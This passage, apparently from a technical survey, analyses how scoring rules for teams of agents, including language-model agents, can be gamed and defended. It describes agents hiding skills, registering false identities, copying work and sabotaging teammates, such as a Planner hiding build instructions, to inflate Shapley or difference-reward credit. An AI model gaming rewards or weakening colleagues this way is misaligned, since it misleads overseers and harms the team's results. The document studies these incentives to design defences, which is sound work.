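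It also creates a reason to hide skills. Suppose the team needs skill a and either b or c. Skill a scores 2/3, and b and c score 1/6 each, so an agent that holds both b and c gets 1/3. If it hides c, a and b appear equally necessary, and the agent gets 1/2 even though the team's result hasn't changed. A software agent could do this by hiding that it knows a second way to do its job.

Yokoo and colleagues propose the anonymity-proof core. A division of the result is in the core if no group of players could obtain more by itself than the division gives it. The anonymity-proof core extends this to a schedule that specifies a division for every set of skills agents might declare. Each division must be in the core, with skills as the players, and hiding a skill must never increase an agent's share. Yokoo and colleagues prove that a schedule meets these conditions exactly when it does not depend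 on agents' names, distributes the full result, leaves no group better off alone, and resists hidden skills, false names and collusion.

In the example with a and either b or c, the only core division gives everything to a. If b received anything, a and c could do better without it, and the same goes for c. The agent that holds both b and c therefore gains nothing by hiding c, because it gets nothing either way, even though the team can't do without it.

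Sometimes no such schedule exists. If any two of three skills are enough for a result of 1, the core has to give every pair at least 1, which requires a total of 1.5 when only 1 is available. In such cases, Yokoo and colleagues let each group receive up to ε less than it could obtain alone, and choose the smallest ε that works, which is 1/3 here. Such a schedule always exists and still resists all three manipulations, but some groups may now prefer to leave.

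Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, point out that finding a schedule in the anonymity-proof core means solving a linear program with on the order of n × 2^n variables, or about 21 million for 20 skills. Their alternative needs only one set of Shapley values. The scorer calculates the Shapley value Sh(s, T) of each skill s in the full list T and keeps it as a fixed weight. When the agents declare a set S, skill s receives

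v(S) × Sh(s, T) / (the sum of Sh(t, T) over all skills t in S).

In the example, the weights are 2/3 for a and 1/6 each for b and c. An agent that declares b and c gets 1/3. If it hides c, it gets (1/6) / (2/3 + 1/6) = 1/5. Hiding a skill always lowers the agent's share because it takes the same weight off the agent's total and the team's total. Losing a skill also can't raise the team's result.

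This rule gives up the null-player property. Ohta and colleagues prove that no efficient rule can keep that property and also make hiding skills unprofitable. Suppose there are four skills, and a and b together achieve a result of 1, as do c and d. If the agents declare only a, b and d, then d adds nothing, so a and b must share the whole result. An agent that holds a, b and c could therefore hide c and collect the whole result. To make hiding c unprofitable, the rule must pay a, b and c at least 1 between them when all four skills are declared. The same argument applies to every set of three skills. Each skill belongs to three of the four sets, so adding the four requirements shows that three times the total payment must be at least 4. The total must then be at least 4/3, which is more than the 1 available.

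Under the anonymity-proof Shapley value, all four skills have equal weight, so d gets a third of the result in a team where it does nothing. Only a skill that would be useless in every possible team gets zero. The rule also satisfies only weaker forms of symmetry and additivity. In randomly generated games with 3 to 12 skills, Ohta and colleagues found that matching the ordinary Shapley value would require reallocating about a tenth of the result.

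The model requires the scorer to know every possible skill and what each combination would achieve. That seems unrealistic for the general abilities of language-model agents, but more plausible for credentials and tools, such as access to a customer database, which a platform can list and check. The model also rules out copying, since two identities can never declare the same skill.

### Scoring fixed units of work

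A scorer that can't list skills in advance can still score the pieces of work that agents hand in. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for training data, where the unit is a single data point and each provider owns a group of them. The usual method treats a provider's whole group as one player. The paper shows when this rewards a provider for dividing its data among shell companies.

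Their condition concerns how the result grows with the amount of data. Suppose the average result depends only on the number of data points. Splitting a group raises its expected total if the third difference of this average is positive:

Ū(s + 3) − 3Ū(s + 2) + 3Ū(s + 1) − Ū(s) > 0,

where Ū(s) is the average result with s points. When returns diminish, this means that they diminish more and more slowly, as they do on many learning curves.

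An example with three data points shows why. One provider owns two of them and another provider owns the third. If the successive points add d1, d2 and d3 to the result, the provider with two points scores (d1 + 2d2 + d3)/2 as a single group. If it splits, all three points are interchangeable, so it gets 2(d1 + d2 + d3)/3. Splitting therefore changes its score by (d1 − 2d2 + d3)/6, which is a sixth of the third difference.

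| Added by first, second and third point | Score as one group | Total after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 4 | 13 | 13.33 |
| 10, 6, 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 10, 9, 1 | 14.5 | 13.33 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The last two rows match the examples with A and B, one where the result needed every part and one where any one part was enough. Both rows have the same third difference, so A gained the same amount in both examples.

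Lee and colleagues add an axiom called faithfulness to the standard ones. It requires that a group's score stay the same however the other providers divide up their data. They prove that only one rule satisfies all the axioms, which they call the Faithful Group Shapley Value. It gives each provider the sum of the Shapley values of its individual data points.

A short argument shows why no other rule qualifies. Suppose a provider holds a group of points S. By faithfulness, the score of S would not change if every other point belonged to a separate provider. If S were then split into single points as well, the standard axioms would give every point its Shapley value. By faithfulness, the points outside S must have had those same scores before S was split. By efficiency, S gets the rest of the result, which is the sum of the Shapley values of its own points.

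In the example of the Planner, Coder and Tester, suppose the units are the specification, the front end, the back end and the fault reports. Each unit gets the score that the matching identity got when the Coder split in two, so the Coder gets 66, the Planner 15 and the Tester 9. The Coder gets 66 whether it uses one name or two, so it gains nothing by splitting. But its honest score was 57 when each agent counted as one player, so the Planner and the Tester together lose nine points even if the Coder never tries to cheat.

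The Coder can also change the units, without needing a second name. If each file counts as a unit and the Coder delivers the same program as ten files that are useless apart, its score rises to about 82. The Planner could respond by splitting its specification into pages. Faithfulness protects against regrouping a fixed set of units, so someone other than the agents has to fix the set. For training data, one image or one labelled sentence is at least a natural choice. Software has no obvious equivalent, and agents usually decide how many files, commits or messages to produce. An evaluator could define the units in advance, for example as the modules in an agreed design, but an agent with more modules would still tend to score higher.

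An agent can gain by withholding a unit, as it can by hiding a skill, because faithfulness compares only different groupings of the same work.

Computing the scores is another obstacle. Lee and colleagues give an approximation algorithm whose number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of data points. Its accuracy guarantee assumes that no single point has much effect once the set is large. This assumption is reasonable for training data but not for the files in a program, where one missing file can stop the program from running.

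Copying also remains a problem. In the example of two sellers with identical data, a seller that enters its data twice still gets 2/3 of the credit. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before scoring, and say a general defence against both copying and splitting is still an open problem.

### Discounting work that resembles other work

Agarwal and colleagues leave the identities alone and reduce the payment for similar contributions. Their rule multiplies an entry's estimated Shapley value by

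exp(−λ × total similarity to all other entries),

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 for identical data. With λ = ln 2, an exact copy halves the payment for each entry it duplicates. A seller with c identical entries keeps at most c / 2^(c−1) of its honest payment, which is never more than all of it. The proof allows for a small error from estimating the Shapley values.

They also give a test for other penalties. If f(x) is the factor applied to an entry with total similarity x, the rule resists copying if and only if (c + 1) × f(x + c) ≤ f(x) for every number c of extra copies. With c = 1, one more copy has to cut the factor at least in half.

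But honest work can overlap as well. Suppose agents X and Y search a program for security flaws. Each reports 12, of which six appear in both reports, so the team finds 18. The Shapley value divides each flaw equally among the agents that report it and gives both agents 9. Measured by cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists, the reports have a similarity of 6/12 = 0.5. The discount factor is then 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. The table also shows what happens if X submits its report again under a second name:

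| Rule and behaviour | X's total | Y | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, both honest | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Shapley, X copies its report | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Discounted, both honest | 6.36 | 6.36 | 5.27 |
| Discounted, X copies its report | 3.54 | 4.00 | 10.46 |

The discount keeps agents from gaining by copying, but two honest agents lose 29% of their reward because they found some of the same flaws. The loss grows quickly with the number of agents. Five honest agents who submit identical work together receive only a sixteenth of the work's value. This is a serious drawback for teams of language-model agents, which often run on the same model and are likely to produce similar work.

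Y also loses more than a third of its discounted pay when X makes a copy. X loses even more, but might accept that if it wanted Y off the team. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) calls a rule of this kind only weakly robust because it does not prevent such spiteful copying.

The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that copies someone else's work. If an idle agent Z submits X's report as its own, Z receives 1.77, and X receives 1.77 instead of 6.36.

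The proof also assumes that copies don't change the result, which may not hold if a team uses repeated answers as votes. It further assumes that the similarity measure recognises a copy. Two honest sellers with identical data each get 1/4 after the discount, but if one of them enters two disguised versions that the measure treats as unlike anything else, that seller gets 2/3.

A designer can change the Shapley weights instead of measuring similarity. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) reduces the weights until copying no longer raises an agent's total payoff in games with diminishing returns. The rule keeps the symmetry, linearity and null-player properties but gives up efficiency.

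Other rules calculate the coalition values differently. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* does this for regression models and proves that, under this change, copying a feature leaves payments the same. In a digit-recognition test, *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) found that one party's four replicas of its data did not raise its combined score. Both methods depend on being able to redefine what a dataset is worth, and it is hard to see an equivalent when the result is the number of tests a program passes.

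### Grouping identities by evidence of common origin

Burnat and Davidson propose to group suspicious entries before any scoring takes place. Their quotient semivalue works in four steps:

- For each pair of submitted units, the scorer decides whether the evidence links them. The evidence can be similar content, a shared source or a shared account.
- Linked units form a cluster. Links also work through intermediaries, so if A links to B and B links to C, all three are in the same cluster.
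- The scorer replaces each cluster with a representative, for example by collapsing exact duplicates into one unit.
- It calculates a semivalue, such as the Shapley value, with the clusters as players, and divides each cluster's score among the identities in it.

The choice of representative matters because copies can still affect the result after their names are grouped. For example, ten copies of one training example can still pull a model towards that example. The right choice depends on the material. Keeping one unit per cluster works for duplicates, but would discard half of a program that arrived in two parts.

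The guarantee is exact under two conditions. The manipulation must leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged, and the agent's identities must together receive the same share of each cluster as the agent would under one name. The scorer then calculates the same cluster scores as before and gives the agent the same total. This holds for any semivalue and any coalition values.

Suppose the Coder again registers its front end and back end separately, and the platform knows that one operator runs both. The two parts form one cluster, and its representative is the whole program. The scores are then the ones that the team had before the split:

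| Rule | Planner | Coder | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley by identity, Coder honest | 21 | 57 | 12 |
| Shapley by identity, Coder split | 15 | 66 | 9 |
| Shapley by unit of work, honest or split | 15 | 66 | 9 |
| Shapley by operator cluster, honest or split | 21 | 57 | 12 |

Scoring by unit and scoring by cluster both make the Coder indifferent to splitting. Clustering also keeps the Coder's original score, and the Planner and Tester lose nothing. But clustering only works if the platform has evidence of ownership, and without that evidence the Coder will still collect 66 by splitting.

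For imperfect evidence, Burnat and Davidson prove that an agent's gain is at most

A + L + D + 2Kη.

A is allocation leakage, the extra share that an agent's identities take within a cluster. If the scorer links reports whose similarity is 0.5 or more, the flaw searchers X and Y end up in one cluster worth 18, and dividing it equally among names gives each of them 9. If X adds a copy, it holds two of the three names and gets 12, two more than it would get from copying without a defence. The leakage is (2/3 − 1/2) × 18 = 3, which is X's whole gain. A stricter threshold would separate X's two identical reports from Y's report and leave both agents with 9. Dividing the cluster by the number of distinct reports would also leave both with 9, if the scorer has a fixed rule for who owns a collapsed duplicate.

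L is escaped mass, the total score of the clusters that the manipulation creates and the scorer fails to link to the originals. D is drift, the change in the scores of the clusters that the scorer does match. If the platform misses the link between the Coder's two halves, the front end and the back end, each scores 33. The platform matches the front end to the original program, which scored 57, so D is 24. It doesn't link the back end to the original, so L is 33.

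The last term covers estimation error. In it, K is the number of clusters after the manipulation, and η is the largest error in any cluster's score. With four clusters and a largest error of one test, the term equals 8.

The bound can be loose. For the Coder's undetected split, L + D is 57 while the actual gain is 9, because the bound adds the front end's loss to the back end's score instead of subtracting it. The bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a forecast of an agent's gain. It doesn't cover manipulations that merge several of an agent's own honest clusters, and it extends to the normalised Banzhaf value only under further conditions.

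These guarantees cover payments only. If the team builds its final product from the raw submissions, duplicates can still distort the product.

Burnat and Davidson suggest combining clustering with the Faithful Group Shapley Value. The scorer would first group copies into clusters, then calculate a Shapley value for each cluster and add up the values by owner. Clustering guards against copies, and adding up by owner means an owner's total doesn't depend on how it divides its clusters among names. However, each cluster needs a clear owner, and an agent that can create extra clusters still gains.

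### Evidence for copies and for clean splits

A scorer can find evidence of copying by comparing files, looking for identical passages or measuring how closely two reports agree, but these comparisons don't show who copied whom. Paraphrasing makes copying harder to detect, though a useful paraphrase usually keeps some of the original's content.

A clean split leaves nothing of this kind. Relaxing the similarity threshold doesn't help and may link innocent agents, a problem that Burnat and Davidson also found in simulations. They list account links, behavioural fingerprints, licence records and identity checks as possible evidence of ownership.

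For software agents, the most useful evidence probably comes from the platform that runs them. The platform can record which process launched which agent, whose account pays for the computing, where the rewards go, and which agents share credentials or private memory. Agents can't easily alter records that the platform keeps. Names on commits and agents' descriptions of themselves are much weaker evidence because the agents write them.

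Behavioural fingerprints are also risky, because two unrelated agents that run on the same model can have nearly the same writing style, even though style may help to identify a person. If the platform wrongly decides that the Coder and the Tester have the same owner, their cluster scores 63, and equal division gives the Coder 31.5 instead of 57. The Coder could then raise its share to 42 by splitting in two, a gain by a factor of 1.33, compared with 1.16 if the platform had not tried to link any agents. A platform should therefore require strong evidence before it links two agents, and avoid dividing a cluster's score equally among its names.

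Ownership records also reduce privacy, and a determined operator can get around them by renting accounts and machines from other people. Burnat and Davidson cite Douceur's (2002) argument that a distributed system can't prevent false identities without a trusted authority or a scarce resource. Doing without either can also lead to inefficient outcomes in related problems. For sharing the cost of a common facility, *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2024) proves that the worst-case inefficiency of deterministic, anonymous rules that rule out false names grows in proportion to the number of participants. A marketplace that can't verify who owns an agent could charge a deposit for each name, but the deposit would have to be large, given the earlier figures for the cost of an extra identity.

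## Proofs about weakening the comparison team

An agent with one verified identity can still inflate its score by making its teammates less able to work without it. A two-agent example is enough to show that most attribution rules sometimes reward this.

Suppose agent 2 achieves a result of 1 alone, agent 1 achieves nothing alone, and the two achieve 1 together. Agent 1 makes no difference to any group, so a rule with the null-player property gives it nothing. Agent 1 then takes sole control of a password that the work requires. It enters the password whenever the two work together, so they still achieve 1, but agent 2 now achieves nothing alone. The agents are now interchangeable, so a symmetric, efficient rule gives each of them 1/2, even though agent 1 did nothing to improve the result.

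Every efficient, symmetric rule with the null-player property therefore sometimes rewards sabotage. These rules include the Shapley value and the normalised Banzhaf value. The proof extends to larger teams if the extra members contribute nothing, because the rule gives them zero before and after the sabotage.

Dropping symmetry doesn't help. In the mirror-image case, agent 1 can do everything alone, and agent 2 is useless and gets nothing. But agent 2 can seize the password too, which puts the team in the same position, with both agents required. Both acts of sabotage are unprofitable only if the rule gives neither agent anything in that position. An efficient rule has to give out the full 1, so at least one of them profits.

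A designer can avoid this problem by giving up the null-player property, as equal division does. Agent 1 then gets 1/2 with or without the password, which removes its motive but gives it credit for doing nothing. Giving up efficiency alone does not solve it, because the password still raises agent 1's leave-one-out score from 0 to 1 and its raw Banzhaf value from 0 to 1/2.

### How much sabotage pays under each rule

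The reward depends on how many groups the sabotage damages. In a team of four, an agent might damage something that matters only when its three colleagues all work together, which lowers the value of that one group by d. Or it might remove something that every group needs, which lowers the value of every non-empty group of colleagues by d. If the groups that include the agent do as well as before, its score rises by these amounts:

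| Rule | Only the group of three loses d | Every group of colleagues loses d |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d | d |
| Shapley | d/4 | 3d/4 |
| Raw Banzhaf | d/8 | 7d/8 |
| Equal division | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from the weights that each rule puts on the damaged groups. The Shapley value puts a weight of 1/4 on joining all three colleagues and 1/4 on joining nobody. No agent can lower the value of an empty group. The raw Banzhaf value puts 1/8 on each of the eight groups, one of which is empty. With ten agents, the Shapley figures become d/10 and 9d/10, and the Banzhaf figures become d/512 and 511d/512.

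Averaging over many groups therefore protects well against narrow damage but poorly against broad damage. Broad damage is probably more likely among software agents, since a missing password or build file stops every group that needs it.

Under leave-one-out scoring, nobody's score falls. Under the Shapley value, narrow damage lowers each of the three colleagues' scores by d/12, for a total equal to the saboteur's gain. Under the raw Banzhaf value, it lowers each colleague's score by d/8, for a total of three times the saboteur's gain.

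The normalised Banzhaf value has no fixed figure because it depends on everyone's raw scores. It can be compared with the others in the earlier example of the Planner that hides the build instructions in its private memory:

| Rule | Planner's honest score | After hiding the instructions | Manipulation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 54 | 90 | 1.67 |
| Shapley | 21 | 39 | 1.86 |
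| Raw Banzhaf | 18 | 36 | 2 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 20 | 40 | 2 |

Under the raw Banzhaf value, the Coder neither gained nor lost by splitting in two, but the proportional gain from sabotage is tied for the largest. In tests, the Planner's score rises most under leave-one-out scoring, by 36. These figures show how much sabotage would raise a score, but finding out how often agents or people attempt it requires observation.

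### The manipulations that the Shapley value resists

Basteck and Huettner describe the Shapley value as immune to coalitional manipulations, by which they mean attempts by a group M to raise its members' total score. This only appears to contradict the two-agent proof, because the claim is limited to that kind of manipulation. They set two conditions for immunity.

Reallocation-proofness concerns a group that changes how credit is spread among its own members and subgroups. Write v for the coalition values before the change and w for the values after it. The condition applies if v(M) = w(M) and

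v(S ∪ T) − v(S) = w(S ∪ T) − w(S)

for every part S of the group and every set T of outsiders. In words, the group's own result stays the same, and so does whatever outsiders add to any part of it. (An empty S means that outsiders' results by themselves also stay the same.) If all this holds, the group's total score must not rise.

Weak coalitional monotonicity requires that a group's total score not rise when the group lowers its own value v(M) and nothing else changes. Otherwise a group could raise its score by hiding some of what its members can do together, or by signing an agreement that reduces what they could obtain without the others.

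The advertising example shows that the details of the first condition matter. Email alone scores −10 because customers treat it as spam. The managers of search and email credit 12 more conversions to email alone, raising that score to 2. Email and display together originally scored 1, so display added 11 to email. If the managers also raise the joint score to 13, display still adds 11. Email's Shapley value then rises by 6 and search's falls by 6, so the pair gains nothing. If they leave the joint score at 1, display appears to lower email's score by 1. Email's Shapley value then rises by 4 while search's and display's each fall by 2, so the pair gains 2.

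The Shapley value passes the first test because an outsider's score depends only on the outsider's own marginal contributions. If the group doesn't change those, every outsider keeps the same score. The whole team's total is also unchanged, so the group's combined score must stay the same. Basteck and Huettner prove that, except in teams of two, the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule with the null-player property that meets both conditions.

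A stronger version of reallocation-proofness lets the group change the value of any mixture of some of its members and some outsiders. Equal division is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it, again except in teams of two.

Let the group be everyone except agent i. The group can change every coalition value except three: the results of agent i alone, of the group, and of the full team. Since the group's total score must not change when it does this, agent i's score can depend only on those three numbers. There is always another team with the same three numbers in which a coalition's result depends only on its size. The members of that team are interchangeable, so agent i gets an equal share there. Because the three numbers are the same, agent i must also get an equal share in the original team.

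All these conditions hold fixed what outsiders achieve by themselves. When agent 1 seizes the password, what agent 2, the outsider, can achieve by itself falls from 1 to 0. The Shapley value can therefore meet both of Basteck and Huettner's conditions and still reward the sabotage.

Another property, Young's strong monotonicity, helps explain the weakness. It requires that an agent's score never fall when its marginal contributions to all groups stay the same or rise. Basteck and Huettner point out that this deters agents from deliberately underperforming. However, an agent can increase its marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) equally by raising the first term or lowering the second, and a rule that uses only marginal contributions cannot distinguish the two.

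One compromise is to mix the Shapley value with equal division. Basteck and Huettner cite an earlier theorem by Casajus and Huettner that, except in teams of two, such mixtures are the only efficient, symmetric rules with a weaker form of Young's property. Under an even mixture, hiding the build instructions would raise the Planner's score from 25.5 to 34.5, a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.86 under the Shapley value alone. But the even mixture would give 11.25 to a Notetaker who joins the team and contributes nothing.

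### Why difference rewards seemed safe

Engineers who train groups of learning agents looked for a score that an agent could raise only by raising the team's result. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) studied routers that forward packets through a network. When each router picks the lowest-cost path for its own packets, the routers can clog paths that others need. In their simulations, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with this approach than with routers that learned from difference rewards.

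Wolpert and Tumer call a score "factored" if a change in one agent's action raises that agent's score exactly when it raises the team's result. The more common term now is "aligned". Difference rewards are aligned because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does. If a better specification brings the team from 90 tests to 96, the Planner's score also rises by six, and nothing the Planner writes can change the 60 tests that the team would pass with a stock specification. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the general principle that a score is aligned if it subtracts from the team's result any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own move, whatever default the scorer chooses.

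The team's result is also aligned when nothing is subtracted from it. Wolpert and Tumer prefer the difference because it removes much of the noise that other agents create, so an agent can more easily learn what its own action achieved.

An action can also have later effects, so they define its effect set as everything that would later be different if the agent had acted differently. They prove alignment if the comparison replaces the whole effect set with fixed values. The proof is the same as before, since the subtracted term contains nothing that the action affected.

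This remedy can be drastic. Suppose the Planner speaks first and its specification influences everything the Coder and the Tester do. The comparison then has to replace all of their work, as well as the Planner's, with fixed values. This makes the comparison a constant, so the Planner's score is the team's result minus that constant. The more an agent influences its teammates, the closer exact alignment comes to scoring that agent on the team's result.

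In practice, Wolpert and Tumer replaced only part of the effect set. They ignored, for example, how one router's choices affect what other routers learn. They concede that this left the scores not exactly aligned. The routers still did well, but they chose routes by looking up similar past situations, and a more capable agent might find and exploit the misalignment.

### How early acts undermine alignment

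*General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) describes an experiment designed to break difference rewards. Agents chose which night of the week to attend a bar. Some were leaders, and each leader had two followers who had to attend on the same night. A leader's difference reward was based on a comparison that removed the leader's attendance but left the followers on the night the leader had chosen.

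Suppose a leader chooses between Monday and Tuesday for itself and its two followers. On Monday the three would produce 10 and the followers alone would produce 9, so the leader would score 1. On Tuesday the three would produce 4 and the followers alone would produce nothing, so the leader would score 4. The leader therefore chooses Tuesday, and the team produces 6 less than it would have on Monday. With the payoffs that Wolpert and colleagues chose as a worst case, leaders who maximised their scores reduced the team's result to its minimum.

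Scoring each leader and its followers as one unit fixed the problem. After 500 weeks, a program looked for agents whose choices were correlated and grouped them in threes, and the team's result quickly rose to the optimum. The drawback is that all members of a unit get the same score, and a team whose members all influence each other would become a single unit.

The Planner's trick works in much the same way, but across tasks. If it hides the build instructions on Monday, the comparison team fails on Tuesday, which lowers the number that the scorer subtracts. Tuesday's score is still perfectly aligned with what the Planner does on Tuesday, because by then the Planner can no longer change the comparison. A score can therefore be aligned at every separate moment and still reward the Planner for weakening the comparison team over time.

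Starting the comparison at the beginning avoids this, as a related result on blame illustrates. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) divides among agents the blame for the gap between a team's result and the best it could have achieved. One of its rules blames an agent for how much it alone could have improved the result, with its teammates' policies fixed from the start. The agent's own behaviour can't change the best result it could have reached with those teammates, so a better team result always means less blame.

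Shapley blame lacks this property because it also counts how much the others could have improved if the agent's own behavior had stayed the same, and the agent can influence that amount. Suppose agent 1 chooses between two designs. The plain design yields 5 however well agent 2 works. The ambitious design yields 4 with agent 2's actual work and would yield 10 with perfect work.

| Agent 1's design | Result | Shapley blame, agent 1 | Shapley blame, agent 2 | Agent 1's blame for its own possible improvement |
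|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Ambitious | 4 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 |

Agent 1 makes the team worse off but avoids most of its Shapley blame, because agent 2 now appears to be the obstacle. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose another rule that avoids such perverse incentives, but it does not assign all of the shortfall to the agents.

### Where recent methods start the comparison

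Several methods from 2026 restore a past state and run the team again. They differ in how far back they go, and therefore in which earlier acts can still distort the comparison:

| Method | Start of the comparison | What it replaces | Earlier acts that can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moghaddasi, for training | The current step | One agent's treatment of the fire, for one step | All previous steps |
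| Moghaddasi, for grading | A saved moment | One action, with a replay to the end | All previous steps |
| Chen and colleagues | Just before a message | That message | All previous messages |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Just before an agent's turn | That turn | None in the task, if each agent acts once |
| Li and colleagues | The original question | The Thinker's whole output | None in the task |

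Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trains eight simulated hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft to contain a fire. The simulator repeats a step without one agent's water or firebreak and measures how much more would have burned. Random events and every other agent's position, water supply and timers stay the same, so the difference comes only from the missing water or firebreak.

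In this simulator, an aircraft can't drop water next to a ground crew, so a crew that moves in can block a drop. The one-step replay still treats that drop as blocked, so the crew gets credit for the cell it wets and loses none for the larger area the aircraft could have covered. Despite this loophole, difference rewards trained better teams than a shared reward did. The average burn score, where lower is better, fell from 26.6% to 20.9%.

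Chen and colleagues take their replacement messages from the same agent and use the average result of those alternatives as the baseline. This choice matters as much as the starting point. Consider a simplified Planner that can leave the build instructions in the repository or remove them, and can later supply them or stay silent. The team passes 90 tests unless it never gets the instructions, in which case it passes none. Assume that the Planner normally removes the instructions half the time, and after removing them supplies them 80% of the time. Its expected scores are then:

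| Comparison | Leaves the instructions | Removes and later supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Later message against silence | 0 | 90 |
| Planner silent from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Both messages against the Planner's usual alternatives | 9 | 9 |

Comparing the later message with silence rewards the Planner for solving a problem it created. In the last row, the expected result is 81 at the start and 72 once the instructions are gone. Removing the instructions lowers the Planner's score by 9 and supplying them later raises it by 18. The total is 9, the same as for leaving them in place. The scorer must count both messages to prevent the Planner from profiting this way. If it counts only the later one, the Planner gets 18 for removing the instructions and then supplying them.

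Scores of this kind are useful for training but are a poor basis for paying agents. An agent that always sends the same excellent message scores zero because that message is no better than what it usually sends.

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, extend Wolpert and Tumer's approach to agents that act one after another. They hold fixed what the agent saw before its turn, then compare the expected result after its action with the expected result before it. The score includes the action's effect on later agents. If every agent acts only once, no agent's own actions in the task can alter its baseline. If an agent gets a second turn, its first action is part of the fixed history used to calculate its second baseline.

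Deshmukh and colleagues avoid re-running the environment by estimating the team's result as the sum of each agent's separate contribution. In a simple test with 16 agents, the error in the scores was a thirtieth of the error under a shared reward. But a plain sum can't represent contributions that interact, such as a specification that is worthless without a Coder, so in those cases they add terms for pairs of agents.

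Li and colleagues have the Solver answer the original question without the Thinker. They state explicitly that the comparison must not depend on what the absent agent did in the current run. Under that condition, subtracting the Solver's solo result doesn't bias the training signal.

However, the condition covers only the current run. Li and colleagues train the two models together, so the Thinker's habits may influence what the Solver learns. If the Solver came to rely on the Thinker's notes, it would do worse alone, so the Thinker's score would rise in later rounds even if its thinking had not improved. Li and colleagues also train the Solver on a signal that combines its team and solo results, which should limit this dependence.

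### What it costs to keep the comparison clean

The most direct remedy is to branch before the agent's first influence. Within a task, that means restoring the state before the agent's first turn, as Yang and colleagues proposed. If the agent wrote to a shared repository or to its teammates' memory in earlier tasks, the scorer has to restore a state from before those writes. The scorer can't undo some effects, such as emails a customer has already read.

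Each agent also needs its own branch, run forward from that point. *Look Back* (2026) counts one extra run per agent for difference rewards, so scoring a team of 60 once takes 61 runs. Starting the branches earlier makes them longer, which leaves more time for chance events to obscure the effect of one agent.

Chen and colleagues measured how reliably repeated runs rank four alternatives for a team's opening message. They ran the team four times with each alternative and checked whether two halves of the runs ranked the alternatives alike. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Most of the drop occurred because the first agent in the long chain only restates the question, so its alternatives were nearly equal in value, but the noise also roughly doubled. A scorer may need many more runs to detect a subtle early act.

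A clean branch aligns the leave-one-out score but not the Shapley value. Suppose an agent in a team of three changes its methods so that it achieves 12 more alone and the full team achieves 6 less. The Shapley value gives a weight of 1/3 to the agent's contribution when working alone and 1/3 to its contribution to the full team, so its score rises by 2, while its leave-one-out score falls by 6. Leave-one-out scoring is the rule most exposed to narrow sabotage and benefits most from protecting the comparison. The agents must still behave normally in the re-runs, which is a separate problem. Truth-Shapley, a machine-learning rule, addresses it for misreporting.

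When an agent's influence spans many tasks, the scorer can compare the team with teammates that the agent never met. For software agents, this can be as simple as keeping copies of the Coder and the Tester, including their files and memories, from before they first worked with the Planner. Suppose the full team passes 90 tests in each of these cases:

| What the Planner did earlier | Tests that the Coder and the Tester pass without it | Planner's score against them | Planner's score against unmet copies |
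|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 36 | 54 | 54 |
| Taught the Coder to plan | 60 | 30 | 54 |
| Hid the build instructions | 0 | 90 | 54 |

The usual comparison rewards the Planner for hiding information and penalises it for teaching. Using copies of its teammates that have never met the Planner removes both incentives, and the Planner also gets credit if its teaching improves the full team's result.

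But copies become outdated. If the Coder learns from its own experience and brings the team to 96, the old copies still pass 36, and the Planner's score rises to 60 because of an improvement it had no part in. The scorer can reduce this error by giving the copies similar experience with other planners, but this requires more runs. For models that train together, as Li and colleagues' do, this would require training another Solver without the Thinker.

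The third remedy is to drop the comparison and reward only the team's result, which leaves nothing to weaken. Economists have reached a similar conclusion about the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a payment scheme known from auctions. In its usual form, it charges each participant for the losses its presence causes others, so the participant's gain equals its marginal contribution to the total benefit. *Implementation with ex post hidden actions* (Koch, 2020) shows that participants may stop reporting truthfully if they can take hidden actions that affect preferences over the outcomes.

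*Mechanism Design with General Ex-Ante Investments* (Matsushima and Noda, 2019) studies hidden actions that participants take beforehand. It finds that fewer payment rules work as those actions become more varied. When participants can shift circumstances in many directions, only the simplest version of VCG works. In that version, a participant's gain is the total benefit plus a constant, so the participant has no comparison to influence.

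Rewarding only the result makes learning slower, because an agent can hardly distinguish its own effect from everyone else's. Wolpert and colleagues tested this with 168 agents and no leaders or followers. A shared reward eventually led the agents to the best attendance pattern, but it took more than four times as long as difference rewards when one night counted and more than 30 times as long when all seven did. Shared rewards can also hurt language-model teams. Chen and colleagues trained a pair of models on mathematics problems, and the pair answered 74.5% correctly when every message got the same score, against 82.8% when each message got its own. Li and colleagues had mixed results. Removing the Thinker gave gains of 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward on the same set of problems, but on another set one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45%.

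The payments can also add up to more than the team's result. If the Planner, the Coder and the Tester each receive the full 90, the evaluator pays out 270. It could charge each agent a fixed fee of 60, which leaves 30 each and a total of 90. But if the team's result improves to 96, each agent receives 36, and the evaluator owes 108.

Equal division always stays within the budget, but in a team of three it gives an agent only a third of any improvement it makes, so the agent may not do work that takes more effort than that share is worth. It also leaves identity splitting profitable.

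## Models and training experiments on effort moved to scored steps

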